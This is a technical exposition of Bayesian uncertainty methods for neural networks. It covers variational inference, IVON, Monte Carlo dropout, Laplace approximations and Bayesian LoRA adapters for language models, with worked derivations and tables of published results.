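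The KL divergence is not symmetric. It is averaged over $q$, so it heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalizes leaving out a region that the posterior covers. If the posterior has two separate peaks, the best single Gaussian usually covers one and misses the other. Variational methods therefore tend to underestimate uncertainty, and some doubtful cases may have too low a predictive entropy to be sent for expert review.

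### Bayes by Backprop

A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix over the weights of ResNet-18 would need a covariance for every pair of weights, about 60 trillion numbers, or 240 terabytes at four bytes each. The usual choice is a diagonal Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent and needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each.

To train it by gradient descent, one has to differentiate an average over $q$ with respect to the numbers that define $q$. The reparameterisation trick makes this easy by writing each sampled weight as

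$$\theta = m + \sigma \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The randomness now comes from $\varepsilon$, which does not depend on $m$ or $\sigma$. If $g$ is the ordinary gradient of the loss at the sampled weight, the gradient for the mean is $g$ and the gradient for the standard deviation is $g\varepsilon$.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, built an algorithm called Bayes by Backprop on this trick. Each step goes as follows:

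1. Draw fresh noise $\varepsilon$ for every weight and compute $\theta = m + \sigma\varepsilon$. The algorithm stores $\rho$ and sets $\sigma = \log(1 + e^\rho)$, which keeps $\sigma$ positive.
2. Compute the loss on a minibatch with these weights, and add a share of the divergence from the prior.
3. Find the gradients by backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, and update $m$ and $\rho$.

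On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 units misclassified 1.88% of the test digits after ordinary training and 1.36% after training with dropout. Bayes by Backprop reached 1.32% with a prior that mixed a wide and a narrow Gaussian, but with a plain Gaussian prior its error was 2.04%, worse than ordinary training.

The fitted widths did carry information. When Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights by $|m|/\sigma$ and set the lowest 95% to zero, the error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

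The method did not scale well to larger networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) lists the suspected causes, including noisy gradients and poor priors. Another difficulty is the size of the divergence term. With ten classes, guessing at random gives a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ per image, or 115,000 over all the training images in CIFAR-10. Narrowing the distribution of every weight in a ResNet-18 tenfold adds about 2.3 per weight to the divergence, or 25 million over its 11 million weights. The objective can therefore favour leaving most weights close to the prior, regardless of the training images. Shen and colleagues' list includes a theoretical paper by Coker and others (2022), *Wide mean-field Bayesian neural networks ignore the data*, where "mean-field" means that the weights are independent under $q$.

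Training a large vision transformer from scratch with variational inference is very difficult, so one option is to start from a pre-trained network. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a diagonal Gaussian approximation to the posterior over all 305 million weights of a vision transformer, using a prior centred on published pre-trained weights.

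### One step of IVON

Shen and colleagues train from scratch with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It also fits a diagonal Gaussian, but sets the widths from the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the slope changes as a weight moves. Where curvature is high, a small change in a weight raises the loss a lot, so that weight's distribution should be narrow.

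For each weight, IVON stores the mean $m$, a running average $\bar g$ of the gradient and a running average $h$ of the curvature. Two constants apply to all the weights: $\lambda$, usually the number of training examples, and $\delta$, a penalty on large weights that acts as the prior. One step has five parts:

1. Sample a weight, $\theta = m + \sigma\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the minibatch gradient $\hat g$ at $\theta$, and update $\bar g$.
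3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$, and move $h$ a small fraction $r$ of the way towards it:
$$h \leftarrow (1-r)h + r\hat h + \frac{r^2 (h-\hat h)^2}{2(h+\delta)}$$
4. Move the mean against the gradient, with smaller steps where the curvature is high: $m \leftarrow m - \alpha(\bar g + \delta m)/(h+\delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
5. Reset the width: $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$.

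Although the curvature estimate uses only a gradient, averaging it over samples can recover the curvature. Suppose the mean is $m = 1$, where the loss has slope 1 and curvature 4. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, $h = 3.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the width is 0.005. If the sample lands one width above the mean, the gradient is 1.02 and the estimate is $1.02 \times 0.005/0.005^2 = 204$. If it lands one width below, the gradient is 0.98 and the estimate is −196. The average of the two estimates is 4, the true curvature.

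Each estimate is extremely noisy, so $r$ is tiny. Shen and colleagues found that 0.00001 worked well. At that value, the sample above the mean moves $h$ from 3.9 to 3.902. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no averaging of gradients, the mean moves from 1 to 0.972.

A run of negative estimates could push $h + \delta$ below zero, and step 5 would then require the square root of a negative number. The last term of the update rules this out. With $u = h + \delta$ and $d = \hat h - h$, the new value of $h + \delta$ is

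$$u + rd + \frac{r^2d^2}{2u} = \frac{(u+rd)^2 + u^2}{2u},$$

which is positive whenever $u$ is.

These steps need about as much computation as those of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Like IVON, Adam computes one gradient per step and stores two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. IVON replaces the squared gradient with the curvature and adds one random draw. An earlier related method had to square the gradient of each training example separately, and took 0.68 hours to train a small image classifier that IVON and Adam each trained in 0.38 hours.

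### How far full-weight training has gone

Shen and colleagues used IVON to train versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from scratch on 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for a better model. The comparison was with AdamW, a common variant of Adam:

| Weights | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, IVON | Training hours, AdamW | Training hours, IVON |
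|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | – | – |

IVON was slightly better at every model size. Training took 23% longer for the smallest model and 19% longer for the middle one, which is more than the "nearly identical" computation described in the paper's abstract but far less than the time needed to train a second network. Averaging the predictions of several sampled networks lowered the perplexity further, but only with more than eight samples.

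On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with IVON classified 77.5% of the images correctly, against 75.2% with AdamW and 76.6% with plain gradient descent. Its calibration error was 0.022, against 0.066 with AdamW and 0.038 with gradient descent. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to models that answer questions about pictures, and improved how well they decide when not to answer.

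A newer variant improves on IVON but needs more computation. In *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026) trained the 125-million-weight GPT-2 again, on about 50 billion tokens. They reduced the noise in the updates by correcting them with gradients from much larger batches. Perplexity fell to 17.4, against 18.0 for IVON and 18.4 for AdamW. However, tripling IVON's batch size gave similar results for the same computation as the new variant. These models are very small compared with current language models, for which most Bayesian work covers only small adapters.

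IVON's widths also depend on the starting value of $h$, which the user chooses. With $r = 0.00001$, that value still has a weight of about 0.37 in the running average after 100,000 steps, the length of Daheim and colleagues' runs. In Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a starting value of 0.5 gave a calibration error of 0.007, and a value of 0.01 gave 0.102. At 0.001, the network classified about 10% of the images correctly, which is chance. Users can easily find a good starting value by trial, but the fitted widths then depend on that search as well as on the training data.

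### Dropout as variational inference

Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that no unit can rely too heavily on any other. Normally all the units are on at test time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at test time, runs each input through the network $T$ times with different random masks, and averages the outputs.

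To see why it counts as variational inference, take a layer with weight matrix $M$. Switching off an input unit has the same effect as setting a column of $M$ to zero:

$$W = M \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ 0 & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the dropout rate. Each random mask $z$ gives a different weight matrix $W$, so the masks define a distribution $q$ over weights. Training adjusts the parameters $M$ of $q$. Gal and Ghahramani showed that the usual dropout loss with a penalty on large weights approximates the variational objective for this $q$. The underlying Bayesian model is a deep Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions.

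The method became popular, especially in medical imaging, because any network trained with dropout could now produce an uncertainty estimate without retraining. Gal and Ghahramani suggested passing uncertain inputs to a person, and gave the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code.

In one experiment, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii. Far beyond the measured years, an ordinary dropout network confidently predicted a senseless value. With dropout left on during prediction, the value was still senseless, but predictions varied widely between passes, which would show a reviewer that the network was uncertain.

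### The dispute over the dropout rate

In a Bayesian model, uncertainty about the weights should shrink as data accumulate, but with a fixed dropout rate it can stay the same. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $m$, every input and target equals 1, and dropout removes the weight in 10% of passes. Those passes output 0 whatever $m$ is, so training under squared error sets $m = 1$ to fit the rest. At test time, 90% of passes output 1 and 10% output 0, so the standard deviation is 0.3 whether the model was trained on ten examples or 10,000. A Bayesian posterior with a wide prior and an assumed noise variance of 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.32 after ten examples and 0.01 after 10,000.

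Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that duplicating the whole dataset any number of times does not change the distribution that dropout produces. They called the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data do not arrive as exact copies, but it shows that the method does not tie the dropout rate to the amount of evidence. In an earlier paper, *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband and others had reported that they could not get effective uncertainty estimates from dropout on a small regression problem.

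Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, went further and called the method essentially non-Bayesian. They fitted a regression model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is known. Dropout on ten weights can produce only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ functions, and none was the true one, so dropout gave the true function zero probability. The dropout posterior also has many separate peaks, while the true posterior has only one.

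Rejecting a method because it gives the truth zero probability is harsh. A deep ensemble would fail the same test, since it also consists of a finite number of weight settings, and ensembles often predict very well. A more serious problem is that the user picks the dropout rate, often for accuracy. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), for example, a search over dropout rates found the highest accuracy between 8% and 18%, and the study settled on 12.5%. The rate also determines how much the passes disagree, but the search did not measure the quality of the uncertainty.

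Gal accepted part of the objection in *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017), where he and his coauthors noted that with a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them far without fitting the data badly. They proposed learning the rate along with the weights. The divergence from the prior pushes the rate towards 0.5, where the masks are most random, while the expected loss pushes it towards zero, more strongly as the number of examples grows.

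A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient with respect to $p$, so Gal and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version:

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right)\right)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $t$ is a small constant. A value of $\tilde z$ near 1 switches the unit off. With $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$, $\tilde z$ is almost 0 for most values of $u$ below 0.8 and almost 1 for most values above 0.8.

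They tested this on noisy points along a straight line. With ten points, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, the rates fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the passes disagreed less. Both changes are in the right direction, but rates of 0.2 to 0.4 are still high for a line that 10,000 points determine almost exactly. Osband and colleagues objected that nothing guarantees how fast the rates fall or how close the result comes to exact inference. The argument was still going in late 2025, when *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) appeared.

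If an expert has time for a set number of cases, overestimating the spread does no harm as long as the cases stay in the same order. It can cause problems if the expert instead reviews every case above a fixed threshold. If a hospital retrains its network on ten times as many X-rays at the same dropout rate, predictions may still vary between passes on images that the new data leave little doubt about, and the radiologist would keep receiving them.

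### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has finished training, with weights $\hat\theta$ at a minimum of $U(\theta)$, the training loss plus the penalty from the prior. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the first term that matters in an expansion of $U$ is the quadratic one:

$$U(\theta) \approx U(\hat\theta) + \tfrac12 (\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H\, (\theta - \hat\theta)$$

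$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ at $\hat\theta$. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-U(\theta)}$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximation is a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. It is narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide in directions where the loss is flat.

A model with one weight shows how this works. It gives a positive label the probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta x)$, and the prior on $\theta$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. There are ten training cases, all with $x = 1$, and eight of them are positive. Then

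$$U(\theta) = 10\log(1+e^\theta) - 8\theta + \tfrac12\theta^2.$$

The slope is zero at $\hat\theta = 0.90$, where the model gives a positive label a probability of 0.71. The second derivative there is $10 \times 0.71 \times 0.29 + 1 = 3.06$, so the Gaussian has a variance of $1/3.06 = 0.33$ and a standard deviation of 0.57. With a single weight, numerical integration can find the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.59. The Laplace approximation is slightly off because the posterior is a little lopsided, so its peak is not at its mean. The best Gaussian under the variational objective is closer, with a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.58, because it averages the loss over a region rather than using only the curvature at the peak.

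### Making the curvature matrix affordable

For a real network, $H$ has as many rows and columns as there are weights. It can also have negative eigenvalues, because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, and then $H^{-1}$ is not a valid covariance. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix fixes the second problem:

$$H \approx \sum_{n} J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n + \text{(prior term)}$$

$J_n$ holds the first derivatives of the network's raw scores for training example $n$ with respect to the weights. $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those scores, which for two classes is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. The formula leaves out the scores' second derivatives with respect to the weights. In the full Hessian these are multiplied by the prediction errors, so they matter less when the network fits its training data well. The resulting matrix has no negative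 eigenvalues if the prior is Gaussian.

The matrix is still far too large, so a Kronecker-factored approximation is used to shrink it. This ignores the links between layers and approximates each layer's block by the Kronecker product of two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two factors have a million each. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, note that this version has attracted growing attention because it is simple and scales well.

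A last-layer Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian on the weights of the final layer and keeps every other layer fixed. A classifier with 512 features and ten classes has 5,130 weights in that layer, and their full covariance matrix has about 26 million entries, which fits easily in memory. The method has the same weakness as an ensemble with a shared body, because the final layer cannot recover information that the fixed layers have lost.

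The linearised version also simplifies prediction. Near $\hat\theta$, it replaces the network's score $f$ with a straight-line approximation in the weights:

$$f(x, \theta) \approx f(x, \hat\theta) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so we can compute the score's mean $f(x, \hat\theta)$ and variance $J(x) H^{-1} J(x)^\top$ without sampling weights. Predicting with the linearised model is also consistent with using the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is that model's exact curvature. Weights drawn from the Gaussian can give poor predictions in the original network, where the linear approximation fails.

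In the one-weight example, the score for a new case with $x = 3$ has a mean of 2.69 and a variance of $3^2 \times 0.327 = 2.94$. A standard formula turns a Gaussian score with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ into an approximate averaged probability:

$$p \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

The result is 0.86, compared with 0.94 from the trained weight alone and 0.87 from exact integration. The approximation reduces confidence mostly away from the data. At $x = 1$, where all the training cases lie, averaging lowers the probability only from 0.71 to 0.70.

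Laplace suits a team that already has a trained network and does not want to train another. One disadvantage, according to Wieczorek and colleagues, is that it needs an extra pass through the training data to compute the curvature, which IVON obtains during training.

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, used Laplace and IVON on a small transformer that had to infer arithmetic rules from examples in its input. Under both methods, disagreement between weight samples dropped sharply when the model began to generalise. However, replacing some of the answers in those examples with random ones raised disagreement more under Laplace than under IVON. A review threshold set with one method is therefore unlikely to suit the other.

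### What a single Gaussian misses

A diagonal Gaussian leaves out correlations between weights. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The diagonal Gaussian that minimises the variational objective gives each a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, because it has to fit inside the posterior's long, tilted ellipse. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, the approximation gives a variance of 0.38, ten times smaller than the true value of 3.8. It gives the same 0.38 for a prediction that depends on their difference, where the true variance is only 0.2. The error can therefore change how cases rank by uncertainty, as well as the overall level of uncertainty.

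Le Folgoc and colleagues proposed, as a compromise, a diagonal covariance plus a few directions along which the weights vary together. On their ten-weight regression problem, the plain diagonal version had a KL divergence of 3.2 from the exact posterior. Adding one shared direction reduced this to 1.7 and adding ten reduced it to 0.8, but adding two raised it to 3.8 and adding four raised it to 4.2. The optimiser does not always find the better fit that a richer family contains.

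No single Gaussian can cover separate modes either. The remedy is to fit one around each of several independently trained networks, which combines the variety of a deep ensemble with some spread around each member. Shen and colleagues compared this with the other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-20:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.86 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
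| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Laplace, linearised, last layer | 91.52 | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85 | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.71 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.57 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON networks | 94.37 | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Monte Carlo dropout does well on this test for a method with such weak theoretical support. Its calibration error equals IVON's, and its loss is clearly lower than that of ordinary training. Last-layer Laplace changes little, perhaps because it leaves almost the whole network fixed. The five-network methods have the lowest loss and the highest accuracy, so covering several modes helped more on this test than describing one of them carefully. They also take five times as much compute to train.

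A 2021 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS tested closeness to the posterior more directly. It scored methods by how well their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which the organisers had computed on hundreds of TPU chips. The winning entry combined several networks trained with an early version of IVON.

### Predicting in one pass

Sampling from a fitted Gaussian is easy, but each sample needs its own forward pass. The IVON results in the table average the predictions from 64 samples, so a hospital that scored 1,000 X-rays a day this way would run its network 64,000 times a day.

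Variance propagation replaces the repeated passes with a single one that carries two numbers for each unit, a mean and a variance. Suppose a unit's input has mean $a$ and variance $v$, and the weight on it has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the two are independent, their product has

$$\text{mean } ma, \qquad \text{variance } m^2 v + \sigma^2 a^2 + \sigma^2 v.$$

With $a = 2$, $v = 0.5$, $m = 3$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the mean is 6 and the variance is $4.5 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 4.95$. Most of the variance comes from uncertainty passed on by earlier layers, and little from the weight itself. For a unit with many inputs, the means add, and so do the variances if the products are independent.

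The nonlinear function that follows would make the distribution non-Gaussian. Li and others (ICLR 2025) replace the function with its tangent line at the mean, which keeps the output Gaussian and multiplies its variance by the square of the slope. The final layer then has a Gaussian over the raw scores, which a formula like the one in the Laplace example converts into probabilities. Li and others applied the method to transformers for images and text as well as to simpler networks. It works with any Gaussian over the weights, whether from variational training or from Laplace.

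The tangent line approximates a nonlinear function poorly when the input's variance is large. The ReLU, a common nonlinear function, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a unit's input has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 4.95, about 41% of sampled networks would produce a positive output. But the tangent at −0.5 is flat, so the one-pass method outputs exactly zero with no variance, and that uncertainty is not passed to the next layer. This happens most easily when the weights are very uncertain, which is also when an accurate score would be most useful to the expert.

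Older methods of this kind also assume that units vary independently, although units in the same layer share their inputs. Rodemann and colleagues concluded in 2026 that no method that predicts without samples had yet been widely adopted for modern Bayesian networks.

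## Making Bayesian methods affordable for language models

Shen and colleagues trained every weight of a language model with variational inference, but their largest model had only 773 million weights. Developers who adapt a model with billions of weights to a particular task usually keep those weights fixed and train a small add-on. Most Bayesian methods for language models do the same, putting a distribution over the add-on's weights and treating the rest as point estimates.

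With $W_0$ for the frozen weights and $\Delta$ for the add-on, the averaged prediction becomes

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, W_0, \Delta^{(s)}),$$

where each $\Delta^{(s)}$ is a sample from an approximate posterior over the add-on. Here $D$ contains only the examples used for the adaptation, often a few hundred or a few thousand. It does not include the text from which the model learned most of what it knows.

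### The LoRA adapter

The usual add-on is a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation), which Hu and others introduced in 2022. In a layer whose weight matrix $W_0$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The matrix $B$ is $n \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times d$. The number $r$, called the rank, is often 8. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model is at first identical to the original. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

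*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 7-billion-weight model with $d = 3{,}584$. A layer with as many outputs as inputs has $3{,}584^2$ weights, about 12.8 million. Its adapter has $8 \times (3{,}584 + 3{,}584) = 57{,}344$, or 0.45% as many. Developers often attach adapters only to some of the attention matrices and the output layer, which keeps the total small. In one set of experiments on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 (2023), the adapters had 4.48 million weights in total, fewer than a ResNet-18.

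Fine-tuning on little data is also where a point estimate does badly. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, fine-tuned a model on 640 examples from WinoGrande, a test in which the model picks which of two words fills a gap. Accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but the average loss also rose, from 1.66 to 2.61, because the model was far more confident in its remaining mistakes. Aitchison's argument against explicit Bayesian methods does not cover this case.

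### Ways to put a distribution on the adapter

Laplace-LoRA, by Yang and others (2024), was the first of these methods to work well. It applies the Laplace approximation to an adapter after it has been trained. A full covariance matrix for the 57,344 adapter weights in a single layer would take 13 gigabytes, so they used the Kronecker-factored form. One of the two factors for $A$ still has 3,584 rows and columns, which gives it as many entries as the frozen layer, so they replaced it with a low-rank approximation.

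Prediction uses the linearised model, which needs the derivative of every output score with respect to every adapter weight. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* that this is impractical for ordinary text generation. With 4.48 million adapter weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the derivatives for one prediction would fill more than 500 gigabytes, compared with about 70 megabytes for a question with four possible answers. This is one reason to test such methods on multiple-choice questions, where the researcher takes the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescales them to add up to one.

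BLoB, by Wang and others (2024), applies Bayes by Backprop during fine-tuning. It gives each weight in $A$ a mean and a standard deviation and leaves $B$ as a point estimate:

$$W = W_0 + B(A_\mu + A_\sigma \circ \varepsilon)$$

In the layer above, the standard deviations add 28,672 numbers, half the number already in the adapter. ScalaBL, a method by Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, reduces this to 16 per layer. It places a vector $s$ of $r$ numbers between the two matrices, $W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$, and fits a Gaussian to $s$ alone. A sample can then only strengthen or weaken eight fixed components of the adapter, so the distribution leaves out most of the ways the adapter could vary.

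Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, place random switches in the same position between the matrices. Each switch turns one component on or off with a learned probability. With eight components, a layer has only $2^8 = 256$ possible versions, so the distribution over them is discrete, like the one that dropout produces.

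IVON-LoRA trains the adapter with IVON and treats both $A$ and $B$ as uncertain. After training, Cong and colleagues also set to zero the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variance. They compared the method with others on the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 and averaged the results over six multiple-choice datasets. The table gives calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, as papers on adapters usually do, so 18.7 means 0.187.

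| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA, Kronecker-factored | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| Laplace-LoRA, diagonal | 76.4 | 19.9 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean weights only | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

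IVON-LoRA has the best accuracy, while BLoB and the Kronecker-factored Laplace give better probabilities. Much of the gain doesn't require averaging. Using only BLoB's mean weights, which takes a single forward pass, already lowers the calibration error from 18.7 to 10.9. The diagonal Laplace, which ignores correlations between adapter weights, has a higher calibration error than ordinary LoRA, so those correlations matter a great deal here.

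Training-free Bayesianization, by Shi and others (2025), adds Gaussian noise with a single scale to an already trained adapter. A binary search finds the largest scale at which performance on a reference dataset stays within a chosen tolerance. The method is easy to apply, but the user's choice of tolerance determines how uncertain the model appears, much as the choice of rate does in dropout.

An ensemble of adapters is simpler still. Each adapter of 4.48 million weights takes about 9 megabytes at two bytes per weight, against 14 gigabytes for the frozen model, so storing ten of them takes little extra space. But ensembles help much less here than they did on images. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error on the small WinoGrande set of 31.2 for ordinary fine-tuning, 24.7 for an ensemble and 5.2 for Laplace-LoRA.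 The members probably overfit the same few examples and become overconfident together. *Soft Specialists* (2026) proposes training the adapters jointly instead, so that they can represent different readings of conflicting examples.

### Bayesian-LoRA and the comparison on Llama 2

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, put the uncertainty into a much smaller matrix that generates the adapter. For each of the two adapter matrices in a layer, the method works as follows:

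1. Draw a 9-by-9 matrix from a diagonal Gaussian.
2. Pass it through a normalising flow, an invertible function that bends the Gaussian into a more flexible shape. Call the result $U$.
3. Expand $U$ to the size of the adapter matrix by multiplying it on both sides by learned matrices: $A = T_r U T_c + \text{noise}$.

Training minimises the variational objective over the Gaussian, the flow and the learned matrices. If the distribution of $U$ shrinks to a point and the noise vanishes, the method reduces to an ordinary LoRA adapter. Lin and colleagues checked this on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. With almost no randomness, their method had a calibration error of 9.8, the same as plain LoRA, compared with 5.7 for the full version. The settings cap the standard deviation before the flow at 0.1 and the scale of the noise at 0.03, so the fitted widths are not entirely free.

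The main experiment fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on six datasets, with three random seeds each. Bayesian-LoRA averaged four samples, and BLoB averaged ten. All methods shared the same training settings, including label smoothing, which itself discourages extreme confidence. The table shows the calibration errors in percentage points and the accuracy averaged over the six datasets.

| Method | WinoGrande-S | WinoGrande-M | ARC-C | ARC-E | OpenBookQA | BoolQ | Mean accuracy (%) |
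|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 30.8 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 75.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 75.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 75.7 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 76.1 |
| BLoB | 9.4 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 77.6 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 78.0 |

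WinoGrande-S has 640 training examples and WinoGrande-M has 2,560. ARC-C and ARC-E both consist of science exam questions, with the harder ones in ARC-C. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Bayesian-LoRA has the highest average accuracy and is clearly the best calibrated on the smallest dataset. Averaged over all six datasets, its calibration error is 5.0, against 4.8 for Laplace-LoRA and 5.1 for BLoB, so the three are about equal. Temperature scaling does best on ARC-C. Dropout makes little difference on any dataset.

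Bayesian-LoRA did worse on WinoGrande-S than its low calibration error suggests. Its average loss was 0.79, higher than the $\ln 2 = 0.69$ that a model would score by always giving both answers a probability of one half. BLoB scored 0.63 and Laplace-LoRA 0.66. Bayesian-LoRA's combination of high loss and low calibration error suggests that it gave a few wrong answers with extreme confidence. Such answers hardly affect the calibration error, but an expert who reviews only uncertain cases would never see them.

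Small differences in the table are not reliable. Temperature scaling cannot change which answer ranks first, yet its accuracy on WinoGrande-S was 67%, compared with 68% for plain LoRA, so the two results probably come from different training runs. The learning rate and weight decay matter more. When Lin and colleagues tuned both for Bayesian-LoRA on WinoGrande-M, accuracy and average loss improved, but calibration error rose from 3.0 to 7.9.

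The *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* study, from the team that developed ScalaBL, raises a broader objection to these datasets, finding that models often learn almost nothing from fine-tuning on them. For example, a newer 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on ARC-C rose only from 91.2% to 91.8%. In such cases, a Bayesian adapter mainly recalibrates the model's existing predictions, and it takes a lot of computation to do so. Temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and training-free Bayesianization at every size tested on OpenBookQA.

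The same team then fine-tuned that model on WinoGrande training sets of increasing size. The Bayesian methods gave better probabilities with few examples, but the results of all methods converged as the data grew. When calibrated probabilities are the main goal, Samplawski and colleagues recommend collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling. They see the strongest case for Bayesian adapters when the model has little prior knowledge of the subject and few training examples.

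### Training, memory and prediction costs

Lin and colleagues measured costs on WinoGrande-M relative to plain LoRA:

| Method | Trainable weights | Training time | Peak memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 4.48 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 4 samples | 4.48 million | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Ensemble of 3 adapters | 3 times as many | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| BLoB, 4 samples | 1.5 times as many | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
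| Laplace-LoRA | 4.48 million, plus 4.98 million for curvature | 1.12 | 1.004 | 4.36 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 2 samples | 4.9 million | 1.23 | 1.003 | 1.52 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 4.9 million | 1.23 | 1.003 | 2.79 |

With the adapter, Bayesian training takes little compute, but prediction still takes a lot because each sample requires a forward pass that includes the billions of frozen weights. Training the ensemble's members side by side takes three times the memory, which training them one after another would avoid.

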